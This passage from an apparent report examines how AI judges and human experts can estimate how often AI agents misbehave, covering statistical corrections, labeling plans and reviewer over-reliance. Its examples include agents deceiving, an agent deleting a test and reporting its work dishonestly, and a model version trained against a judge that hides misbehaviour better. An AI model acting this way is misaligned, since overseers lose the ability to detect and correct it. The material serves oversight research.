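The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard result on how precise an unbiased estimate can be, to show that no such estimate beats prediction-powered inference with the best weight. If $\rho$ is the correlation between expert and AI verdicts, each expert label is then worth at most

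$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without the judge. The second part shows that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge is wrong at least as often as the model misbehaves.

For example, suppose the model misbehaves on 8% of transcripts and the judge is wrong on 8%. The most useful judge with that error rate catches every violation and makes only false alarms, so it flags 16% of transcripts, half of them wrongly. Every transcript it clears is fine, but a flagged one has a 50% chance of being a violation, which gives a variance of 0.25. The average variance given the judge's verdict is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04, compared with 0.0736 without it. Each expert label is then worth 0.0736/0.04 = 1.84 labels used without the judge. If both rates are $f$, the same calculation gives $2(1-f)$, which approaches 2 as misbehaviour becomes rare.

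The condition is easier to meet in alignment than it may sound, because it compares how often the judge is right with how often the agent behaves well. A judge that is right 96% of the time scores higher than an agent that behaves well 92% of the time. If the developer improves the agent until it behaves well 97% of the time, the limit applies to the same judge. As models behave better, judges therefore have to become more accurate to keep the savings the same.

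In the worked case, the judge is wrong on 4% of transcripts and the agent misbehaves on 8%, so the limit of two doesn't apply. Dorner and colleagues prove a looser limit, $2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the judge's error rate divided by the model's. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, so the limit is a factor of four. But at the actual correlation, even unlimited AI verdicts would make the 400 labels worth only about 790.

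Their experiments with 2024 models support the same conclusion. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using a judge could reduce the number of labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. On expert comparisons of chatbot answers, the possible reduction was below a factor of two for every model. They also found that a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will save labels. In the worked case, a judge that cleared every transcript would agree with the experts 92% of the time but save no labels.

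Newer judges are more accurate, but the models they evaluate have improved too, and the theorem depends only on whether the judge is right more often than the model behaves well. The theorem also applies to cheap human labels. If a majority vote of lay raters is right less often than the model behaves well, their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

### Choosing which transcripts experts label

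A plain random sample wastes some expert time on transcripts that are almost certainly fine. A team can instead divide the transcripts into groups, sample each group at a different rate, and weight each group's result by its size. For a fixed number of labels, the margin of error is smallest when each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size times $\sqrt{r(1-r)}$, where $r$ is the group's violation rate.

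Dividing the 10,000 transcripts only into flagged and unflagged groups barely reduces the margin of error. The best plan assigns 48 of the 400 labels to flagged transcripts, instead of the 24 they would get in a random sample, which narrows the margin from 1.93 to 1.88 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from violations hidden among the 9,400 unflagged transcripts, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't identify which of those are more likely to contain one.

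A graded suspicion score could do much better. Suppose that 250 of the roughly 300 missed violations are among the 1,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores:

| Group | Transcripts | Violations | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 500 | 69 |
| Unflagged, high suspicion | 1,000 | 250 | 133 |
| Unflagged, low suspicion | 8,400 | 50 | 198 |

The margin falls to about 1.3 points. Without the judge, a plain random sample would need nearly 1,600 labels to match that. This plan can exceed the factor of two because that limit assumes plain random sampling, which the plan doesn't use. But the team would need a rough idea of the rates in advance, perhaps from a small pilot, and a score that separates bad transcripts from good ones. On the deception transcripts in the previous section, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating them.

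Judges have reduced the number of labels needed only modestly on real data. Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects and calculated the factor by which a judge could reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed in each. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, the factor stayed below two in every subject. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, it rose above two in six subjects with Claude as the judge and in one with Llama 3.1 405B. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach that includes the judge's true and false positive rates in the estimate and lets them vary between kinds of output.

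For the sensitivity and specificity correction, Lee and colleagues suggest choosing how many real violations and how many harmless examples the experts label. A pilot with about ten of each gives a first estimate of the judge's error rates, which is used to split the remaining labels between the two groups so that the interval narrows most. In the worked case, labeling about 115 violations and 285 harmless transcripts would reduce the margin from 2.8 to 2.3 points. Finding 115 violations is difficult, because at a rate of 8% the experts would have to read about 1,400 random transcripts. They can't take the violations only from transcripts the judge flagged, because its measured sensitivity would then be 100% regardless of how many violations it missed.

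### Rare behaviours

A few hundred labels help least with rare behaviour, and the worst misconduct is usually rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 transcripts contain deliberate deception. A random sample of 400 has about a two-in-three chance of including none of them. If the judge and the experts agree on all 400, the formula gives a correction of zero with no uncertainty, even though 400 agreements are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 0.75%.

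It is better to have the experts read every flagged transcript. The judge from the worked case would flag about 115, of which about six would be real deceptions. That leaves 285 labels for the unflagged transcripts, where the experts would probably find nothing. The team could then be confident that deception occurred at least six times. But finding nothing in 285 transcripts is compatible with a rate of about 1%, so the team could not rule out roughly 100 missed deceptions, when the true number of missed deceptions is four.

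To narrow that range, the team needs evidence about the judge's sensitivity from another source, such as its results on the deliberately trained models in *AuditBench*. However, the judge may catch natural deception less often than the trained kind.

### When later data differ from the sample

Expert labels are expensive, so a team may want to reuse them for a new version of the agent. Whether this is safe depends on what has changed. The table applies the figures from the worked case to two hypothetical new versions. The first misbehaves less often, and the judge catches the same share of its misbehavior as before. The second misbehaves as often as the old version but hides it better, which lowers the judge's sensitivity to 30%.

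| New version | True rate | Flagged | Old 2-point difference added | Old sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves less | 2% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Hides it better | 8% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 3.8% |

Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because of cases like the first row. If the true rate changes but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the older correction remains accurate, while the reused difference becomes inaccurate.

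Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly that condition can fail. AI judges graded two models' answers to the same exam questions, and each judge was scored by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B. Applying one correction to both models in the biology comparison gave a confident result that ranked the better model as worse. On mathematics questions, the judges were more consistent and the corrections worked relatively well.

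Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's score for each model separately, with an interval, and the difference between them. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify using the same correction for both, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference. For alignment, the case in the second row of the table is more worrying, because a developer may produce it by training a model against a judge. Both corrections give false reassurance in that case. The safest course is to label a fresh random sample for every version that matters and use it with prediction-powered inference.

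### When the experts disagree

The corrected rate estimates how often these experts would call a transcript a violation. Lee and colleagues assume that experts don't disagree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. If the experts in the worked case caught every violation but wrongly flagged 2% of harmless transcripts, the true rate would be about 6%, not the 8% the team reported. The 2-point margin would not account for the experts' mistakes, because it reflects only random variation in which transcripts were sampled.

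If one expert labels all 400 transcripts, nobody can tell how much the result depends on how strict she is. Randomly dividing the transcripts among several experts shows how much their strictness differs. Having two experts independently label some of the same transcripts also shows how often they disagree, though not which of them is right.

#### Can an AI judge replace one of the annotators?

When there is no answer key, researchers can test whether an AI judge agrees with a group of human annotators as well as another human would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the AI with each annotator in turn. The AI wins a comparison if it matches the remaining annotators about as well as that annotator does, with some allowance for the AI's lower cost. If it wins at least half of the comparisons, the test supports replacing human annotators with the AI.

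That test needs the same people to label every item, which many projects can't arrange. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement:

1. Draw a random set of items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels, chosen at random, with the AI's.
3. Measure agreement among the labels, corrected for chance, before and after the replacement.
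4. Repeat many times. The AI passes if in about 95% of the repetitions the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

For example, if the humans' agreement score is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the score with the AI included must stay above 0.56. About 100 items were often enough. In tests of 18 models on 20 datasets, the AI passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or in 95 when each model used the best of five prompting methods. The higher figure is somewhat inflated, because it gives a poor judge five chances to pass. The result depended mainly on the task, so a pass on one kind of transcript is weak evidence that the AI would pass on another.

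Both tests measure agreement with people, so an AI judge will pass if it makes the same mistakes as the annotators and may fail if it avoids them. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test where human agreement is below 0.2, because there is then little shared judgement to preserve. For alignment teams, three expert labels per transcript are also expensive, and 100 transcripts at a violation rate of 8% would contain only about eight violations. A judge that passes can still have a biased raw rate, so a team that replaces an annotator with one still needs the correction.

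### Why experts shouldn't just correct the AI's labels

Experts who review only the transcripts that the judge flagged can correct its false alarms, but they will never find the violations it missed. In the worked case, they would confirm about 500 of the 600 flags and report a violation rate of 5%, when the true rate is 8%.

A less obvious problem arises if experts see the judge's verdicts on a random sample, because people tend to go along with a verdict they have already seen. This weakens the correction, which depends entirely on the cases where expert and judge differ. Suppose the experts accept half of the verdicts they would otherwise have rejected. The 12 violations that only they found become 6, and the 4 false alarms they rejected become 2. The corrected rate falls from 8% to 7%, which is less accurate, and the margin of error shrinks from 2.0 to 1.5 points, which makes the estimate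 look more precise.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* adds that the damage grows if developers feed these corrections back to the judge as examples, because the judge then learns from labels that its own verdicts have influenced. According to the essay, it is safer for experts to grade before they see any machine score, but this common practice fails too. It is slow, experts get no help with long answers and complicated rubrics, and they tend to change their criteria as they read. The essay instead proposes that experts decide which information matters for each request and that the AI search the outputs for it. This saves a lot of reading, but a team would still need some independent expert verdicts to find out how often the search goes wrong.

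Independent labels can also become tainted later. If the team adjusts the judge's instructions until its verdicts match the 400 expert labels, the judge will perform better on those 400 transcripts than on new ones, and the correction will be too small. The team should tune the judge on one set of labels and keep another for the correction. Experts may also want to revisit a label after learning that the judge disagreed. If they revisit only those labels, any changes can only bring them closer to the judge's, so a second expert who has seen neither verdict should settle the disagreements.

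## Does showing reviewers the AI's work improve their verdicts?

Reviewers usually become more accurate when they can see an AI's work, but they often end up less accurate than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People with AI help scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a medium to large effect, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone, a small effect (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

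The outcome depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI was better. One team had tested several tasks with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. Participants looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was below the AI's own 73%. Participants classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with help from an AI that also scored 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

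People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most alignment judgements. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and neither did the type of participant.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they provide little evidence about today's language models. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular design. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The newer trials described below all used lay raters, and they mostly keep that arrangement and vary what the person sees.

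### Measuring over-reliance

A reviewer over-relies on the AI when she follows it into an error that she would have avoided alone. Her overall accuracy can rise while this happens. Suppose an engineer judges 100 transcripts, then sees the AI judge's verdicts and may change her own:

| Before she sees the AI's verdict | Transcripts | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Only the engineer right | 10 | 6 |
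| Only the AI right | 15 | 9 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 0 |

Her score rose from 70 to 75, but the AI scored 75 without her. She gave up four correct verdicts (over-reliance) and rejected six of the AI's corrections (under-reliance). If she had always chosen correctly between her verdict and the AI's, she would have scored 85.

Let $k$ be the share of the opportunity (items where only she is right) on which she keeps her verdict, and $s$ the share of the risk (items where only the AI is right) on which she switches. If she never changes a verdict that the AI shares, she beats the AI only when

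$$k\,\Omega > (1-s)\,R.$$

In the example, both sides equal six points. If the risk were three times the opportunity, she would have to accept more than two thirds of the AI's corrections, even if she never gave up a correct verdict. This may be why combinations tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is much stronger. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 proposal by Schemmer and colleagues to measure reliance along these two dimensions.

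Most trials don't collect a verdict before showing raters the AI's work, so we can't calculate $k$ and $s$ from them. Instead, they show different displays to different groups and compare the groups' accuracy separately on items the AI got right and items it got wrong. If assisted raters do worse than unassisted ones on the items the AI got wrong, they are over-relying on the AI.

Comparisons between assisted and unassisted reviewers are easy to get wrong. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues found that the unassisted group had about seven votes per question and the assisted groups had three, because the data still included ratings from before they built their platform. Larger committees vote more accurately, so assistance looked harmful. On another dataset, their software had discarded 26% of the unassisted answers for formatting but almost none from one assisted group, which made that form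 of assistance look helpful. They corrected both problems before reporting their results.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tested assistance on the 280 uncertain sentences that their routing rule sent to people. Assistance had a good chance of working on these sentences, which people already judged better than the AI did. They formed ten separate groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked unassisted, and the others saw various parts of the AI's fact-check, which consisted of search results, quotations from web pages, reasoning about each claim, a verdict and a confidence score.

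The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. The last figure is a calculation from the published results.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but lowered accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. Raters also over-relied on a verdict shown with only a confidence score. Showing the verdict alone produced a smaller drop that could be due to chance. Search results without the selected quotations made no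 clear difference.

The assisted raters relied too much on the AI even though they had read several warnings that it could be wrong. The warnings may have helped a little, but the trial had no group without warnings for comparison.

Quotations probably help because an AI can find a useful source and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, while a rater who sees only the source can draw the right one. For the deleted test, the engineer would see the command that removed the file next to the agent's closing message, without the judge's opinion that the test was obsolete. The judge's reasoning then couldn't sway her, but if the judge missed the deletion, it wouldn't show her that line of the log.

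The best display depends on how accurate the AI is. If we make the rough assumption that the accuracies in the table's last two columns would stay the same as the AI became right more often, quotations would remain the best display until the AI was right on about 74% of the items. Above about 76%, the team would do better to accept the AI's verdict without asking a rater. The full display would be the best choice only between those two figures. Jain and colleagues tried varying the display with the AI's confidence, but this was no more accurate than using one display throughout.

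#### How much of the gain was practice?

To test whether evidence improves the routed system, the researchers collected more ratings from people who were shown the search results and quotations. The majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5% of the 280 uncertain sentences. The system combined their verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the rest and was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no assistance and 87.7% for the AI alone.

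Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice, because the unassisted ratings were from the first round, while the evidence round was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round with a more practised pool of raters, the routed system scored 90.3% when they worked unassisted and 90.5% when they saw evidence, a negligible difference. The full display with a confidence score lowered the score to 88.9%. Individual practised raters judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly when unassisted and 70.0% with the full display, a significant drop.

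We can't tell from the trial how experts would respond. Like the practised raters, they might gain little from the evidence and lose accuracy when they see a verdict. Or they might gain more than lay raters, if they can interpret evidence that lay raters would misread.

#### The cost in time

Every form of assistance slowed the raters down, and raters shown search results or quotations were among the slowest. Raters with quotations completed 14.8 ratings per paid hour in the follow-up round, compared with 25.2 in the first unassisted round. Assistance can't explain the whole difference, because the practised groups, one of them unassisted, averaged only 13.0.

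Showing evidence still seems to take less rater time than collecting extra votes. A single rater with quotations was right on 73.3% of the uncertain sentences and took about four minutes on each. The majority vote of unassisted raters in the first round was right on 71.3%, but it took five to six ratings per sentence, or about 13 minutes of work. The comparison is rough because the raters came from different rounds. On long transcripts, well-chosen extracts might even save each reviewer time, because they would otherwise have to read the whole transcript.

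### Showing candidate answers

Another approach is to show several possible answers, in the hope that the reviewer will recognise the right one. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested a display with GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. Raters used it on items where the model was least confident, and the results cover 122 of these. Individual raters were right 28.4% of the time alone and 38.3% with the display, while the model alone scored 37.7%. Majority-vote accuracy rose less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

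Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on items the model got right and by 5.3 points on items it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be chance. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from items where the model needed no correction. The researchers call this over-reliance, but it doesn't meet the stricter definition, because accuracy didn't fall on the items the model got wrong. It had little room to fall, since raters without help got only about 19% of those items right.

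Showing reviewers the AI's work seemed to help when it saved them effort, for example by narrowing a long text to one hypothesis to check. But on tedious tasks, people accepted wrong suggestions as a shortcut. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing raters up to three candidates from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short explanation but without the model's confidence. Overall, committees of three raters were about as accurate with the candidates (61.7%) as without them (62.5%). But their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items that Sonnet had got wrong when answering alone, and rose by 7.3 points on items it had got right.

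The raters' verdicts had become more like the model's, so combining the two could improve accuracy less. A method that always picked the right verdict when Sonnet and the unassisted committees disagreed would score 78.0%. With the assisted committees, it would score only about 72.4%, even though the committees' own accuracy had hardly changed.

Hiding the ranking didn't stop raters from following it. On the deceptive-message task, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who chose one of the listed candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time, far below chance. On the task of predicting which reply a user preferred, the figure was 16%.

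The explanations may have revealed which reply Sonnet ranked higher. In one case, a user asked whether music can have bad effects on hormones. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether the effects resembled something in a film the user had seen. The user preferred that reply, and so did all three unassisted raters. Sonnet wrote that the other reply was more complete and that the question about the film seemed "out of place without prior context". All three assisted raters chose the other reply. None of the raters could see the earlier conversation, so the objection must have looked sensible.

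#### How strong is this evidence?

These comparisons between groups don't prove that the display caused the difference. Shi and colleagues collected the groups' ratings in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. Still, a difference in who signed up wouldn't easily explain why raters got better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong.

The effect also varied widely between tasks. Seeing the candidates lowered committee accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that need a web search. Sonnet had written those candidates without a search engine, and raters probably accepted poor suggestions instead of looking for the answer. Accuracy rose by more than 30 points on questions about when groups of people should be treated differently, but the committees were still much less accurate than Sonnet.

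The results on household robots are more worrying for safety. On detailed plans that the robot should have refused, committees were right 89.7% of the time without candidate answers and 81.2% with them. Committees were better at approving safe plans when they saw candidate answers, but a missed hazard may do far more harm than an unnecessary refusal.

### Splitting the task into parts

Delegation gives the reviewer only the parts of a task that the AI finds difficult. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, it worked as follows:

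1. GPT-5-mini split each item into subtasks, about nine on average.
2. It answered each subtask and stated its confidence.
3. Raters answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, about a fifth of the total.
4. The model combined all the answers into a final one.

Delegation lowered majority-vote accuracy from 35.2% to 29.5% in the paper's detailed results, although its introduction presents delegation as an improvement. The loss came from the 17 deception transcripts, where unassisted raters were right on nine and the delegated system on none. On the other 105 items, right answers rose from 34 to 36. Gains that look large within single datasets also depend on very few items. For example, a 25-point gain on long reading passages came from four more right answers out of 16. On the graduate-level science questions, right answers fell from six to one out of 12.

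Delegation failed on deception because the model wrote sub-questions about the topic of the conversation instead of the assistant's conduct. When the assistant in a transcript gave gardening advice, the model wrote a list of gardening questions. None of them was about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so the final answer wasn't based on any judgement of that. For the deleted test, a similar system might write questions about which function caused the error and whether the new code runs, but none about whether the agent's report was honest.

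Shi and colleagues changed the method so that the model had to state the overall objective and explain how each subtask served it. They also switched to Google's Gemini. Delegation no longer sharply reduced accuracy on deception, with committees right on 48.0% of the deceptive-message items, compared with 46.9% unassisted. On whether an agent's conduct was suspicious, their accuracy rose from about 61% to 71.7%, the same score as Gemini alone.

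But raters did little independent work and mostly checked Gemini's answers. On the questions about cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. Across all tasks, committee accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on items that Gemini alone got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Delegation also made raters more confident, so a rule that picked the more confident side chose them more often. The routed system was half a point less accurate with these raters than with unassisted ones, though that difference could be due to chance. A team that tests assistance only by the reviewers' own accuracy could adopt a display that makes the whole system slightly worse.

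### Critics and debate

An AI critic lists the flaws it finds in another model's output, and a person decides which are real. The best-known example is CriticGPT, from McAleese and colleagues' *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024). According to summaries by Jain and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, CriticGPT improved the work of individual reviewers, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. This matches the pattern in the meta-analysis. A critic that reports more of the real flaws also tends to report more flaws that don't exist. A reviewer could improve the results by discarding these false reports, if she can recognise them.

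*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so the judge can reach the right verdict on a question she couldn't have answered alone.

In two early studies with people, published in 2022, Parrish and colleagues used hard reading questions and found that neither one round of arguments nor two helped. Later work was more positive. Jain and colleagues summarise the research up to 2024 as showing that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the text a question is about. Without that gap, the judge gains little, and extra rounds add nothing. Some of this work applies less to human reviewers, because the judges in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues were language models.

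Jain and colleagues included a simple debate among their ten conditions. Raters saw two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters judged 64.9% of the uncertain sentences correctly, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters, a difference that could be due to chance. They showed no sign of over-relying on the AI, but the debate didn't help them when the AI was right either. Raters with quotations alone did significantly better.

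The raters may have ignored the debate, which contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides. The debate also had only one round, so neither side could answer the other. This makes it a weak test of debate as its inventors imagined it, but a fair test of what a team would get by asking an existing model to argue both sides.

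Showing opposing arguments therefore had a very different effect from showing candidate answers, although both present alternatives. In the debate, each side had a fact-check supporting it, while in the music example Sonnet's explanations supported one candidate and opposed the other. A team that wants to show alternatives should probably have the AI make the best short case for each.

Debate might suit agent transcripts better than single sentences, though none of the trials described here tested this. An AI that has read a log of thousands of lines has information that an engineer with five minutes lacks, and this kind of gap made debate useful in earlier experiments.

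### Asking for a verdict first

Reviewers can't simply adopt the AI's verdict if they have to record their own before seeing it. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which measures of this kind, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance on the AI. Shi and colleagues recommend trying it but didn't test it.

Reducing over-reliance on the AI doesn't always make reviewers more accurate, because they may also reject its good advice. In the clinician trial described earlier, those who gave an opinion before the AI did scored three points lower than those who went second, so there is no evidence from that trial that going first helps.

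The method is also useful whether or not the reviewer changes her verdict, because her first verdict is independent of the AI. A team can use that verdict for routing or to correct the judge's overall rate. Once someone has established the right answers, the team can also get $k$ and $s$ directly by comparing her first and final verdicts.

Asking for a first verdict means the reviewer must do the whole job before she gets any help. At the speeds in the fact-checking study, a first verdict would take about 2.4 minutes, and looking at the evidence could add up to four more. For long transcripts, this loses most of the time that assistance might save. A team could lose less time by asking for a first verdict on only a random tenth of the items, which would be enough to show whether its reviewers are following the judge too readily.

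### Practice and pay

Practice may have helped raters about as much as the best display did. On the uncertain sentences, unassisted raters improved from 67.3% right to 74.1% between two rounds of the fact-checking study, a gain slightly larger than the six points that quotations had added. But this wasn't a controlled test of training. Some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and those who stayed may have been the better ones.

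Formal training might do more. Jain and colleagues cite work by Pinski and colleagues (2023) suggesting that people work better with an AI when they have learned both their own strengths and weaknesses and the AI's. The software team could train its engineers by showing them past transcripts on which the judge was confidently wrong. This training would take a few hours per engineer and need updating with each new judge.

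Paying raters for accuracy helped less. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus slowed them down and raised unassisted accuracy by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. Unassisted accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong did rise, from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them, with or without the bonus. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had found that higher rewards reduce over-reliance, so the effect may depend on the task or on how easily people can check the AI's claims.

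## Why do human reviewers miss errors in AI output?

A better display reduces some over-reliance, but other causes remain. Reviewers tend to trust a machine that is usually right, and they become less ready to report a problem they rarely see. Their employer may also give them too little time to check, or no power to act on what they find.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Autopilots had not eliminated crashes, partly because crews grew complacent and made worse decisions when the automated guidance was imperfect. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious disease medicine, cites Skitka and colleagues, who thought automated cues make people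 less likely to seek out other information or to use all the information they have.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two resulting errors. People overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its wrong advice. An engineer makes the first error if the judge clears a faulty transcript and she therefore never opens it. She makes the second if she reads the transcript but accepts the judge's wrong conclusion that the deleted test was obsolete.

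Complacency is the broader habit of relying on the system. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. The review traced both complacency and automation bias to how people allocate attention. People skip their own checks most often when they have a lot else to think about. The safety report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions on an annotation task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

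Professional experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was not real, so the experiment shows how strongly radiologists can defer to supposed AI advice, but not how often they do so in a hospital.

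#### Trials with language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% and the other group scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points.

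If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, their scores on the altered ones differed by about 28 points. But no group worked without AI, so we can't tell how much of that gap came from physicians receiving bad advice and how much from their not receiving good advice.

A trial avoids this difficulty if it records each reviewer's own verdict before showing them the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA with its cited sources, and then decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions.

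Physicians kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where they had been right and CORA was wrong, and switched in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where they had been wrong and CORA was right. These are the shares $k$ and $s$ from the previous section. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right on about 87.5% of the decisions. The physicians improved a great deal but still finished about five points below that. They gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice and turned down 61 corrections, so they lost more accuracy by distrusting good advice than by trusting bad advice. In medicine or in a safety review, however, trusting bad advice may do more harm.

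Over-reliance can look rare or common depending on how researchers count it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support, or about 7%, an expert abandoned a correct judgement for an incorrect one from the AI. Chanda's physicians gave up 35% of their right answers when the advice was wrong, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the 7% counts every assessment, including those where the AI was right. Counted the same way, the physicians' figure is only 2.3%. The pathology experts switched from a wrong judgement to a right one in only 29 assessments, so on this measure the AI's advice hurt slightly more often than it helped.

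#### Checking finished work

Alignment reviewers often start from finished AI output, such as a verdict or a report. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians did a similar task, editing AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

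*EduPanel* (2026) had experts check the verdicts of an AI judge that assesses teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors among them. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct verdicts. They caught 51% of the errors in which the judge reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those in which it missed something that was.

The experts revised 21% of their own ratings when the judge was wrong and 17% when it was right, so they often noticed a problem without changing their rating. A team that recorded only final ratings would lose many of those objections.

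A 10% false-alarm rate also becomes a bigger problem when the judge is accurate. Suppose the judge is wrong on 50 of 1,000 verdicts. Experts with these rates would object to 22 of the 50 errors and 95 of the 950 correct verdicts, so fewer than one in five of their objections would be justified.

### When real cases are rare

Suppose a company has 100,000 agent transcripts, 100 of which contain serious misconduct. Its AI judge catches 90% of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The reviewers then receive 90 real cases and 1,998 false alarms, so only 4.3% of the transcripts they read contain serious misconduct. At five minutes each, reading all 2,088 would take one person 174 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work. The reviewers never see the ten bad transcripts that the judge missed.

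A reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 95.7% of the time. Even for a conscientious reviewer, the odds start at about 22 to 1 against a flag being correct. If she finds a clue that is ten times as common in bad transcripts as in harmless ones, the probability of misconduct rises only to 31%. If she reports whichever verdict is more likely, she will clear that transcript. She will usually be right, but she will also clear some of the 90 real cases.

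#### Experiments on rare targets

People tend to miss rare things, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In a laboratory experiment described in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where the share was 50%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, but 12% of the same cancers in the session. Seven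 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the session.

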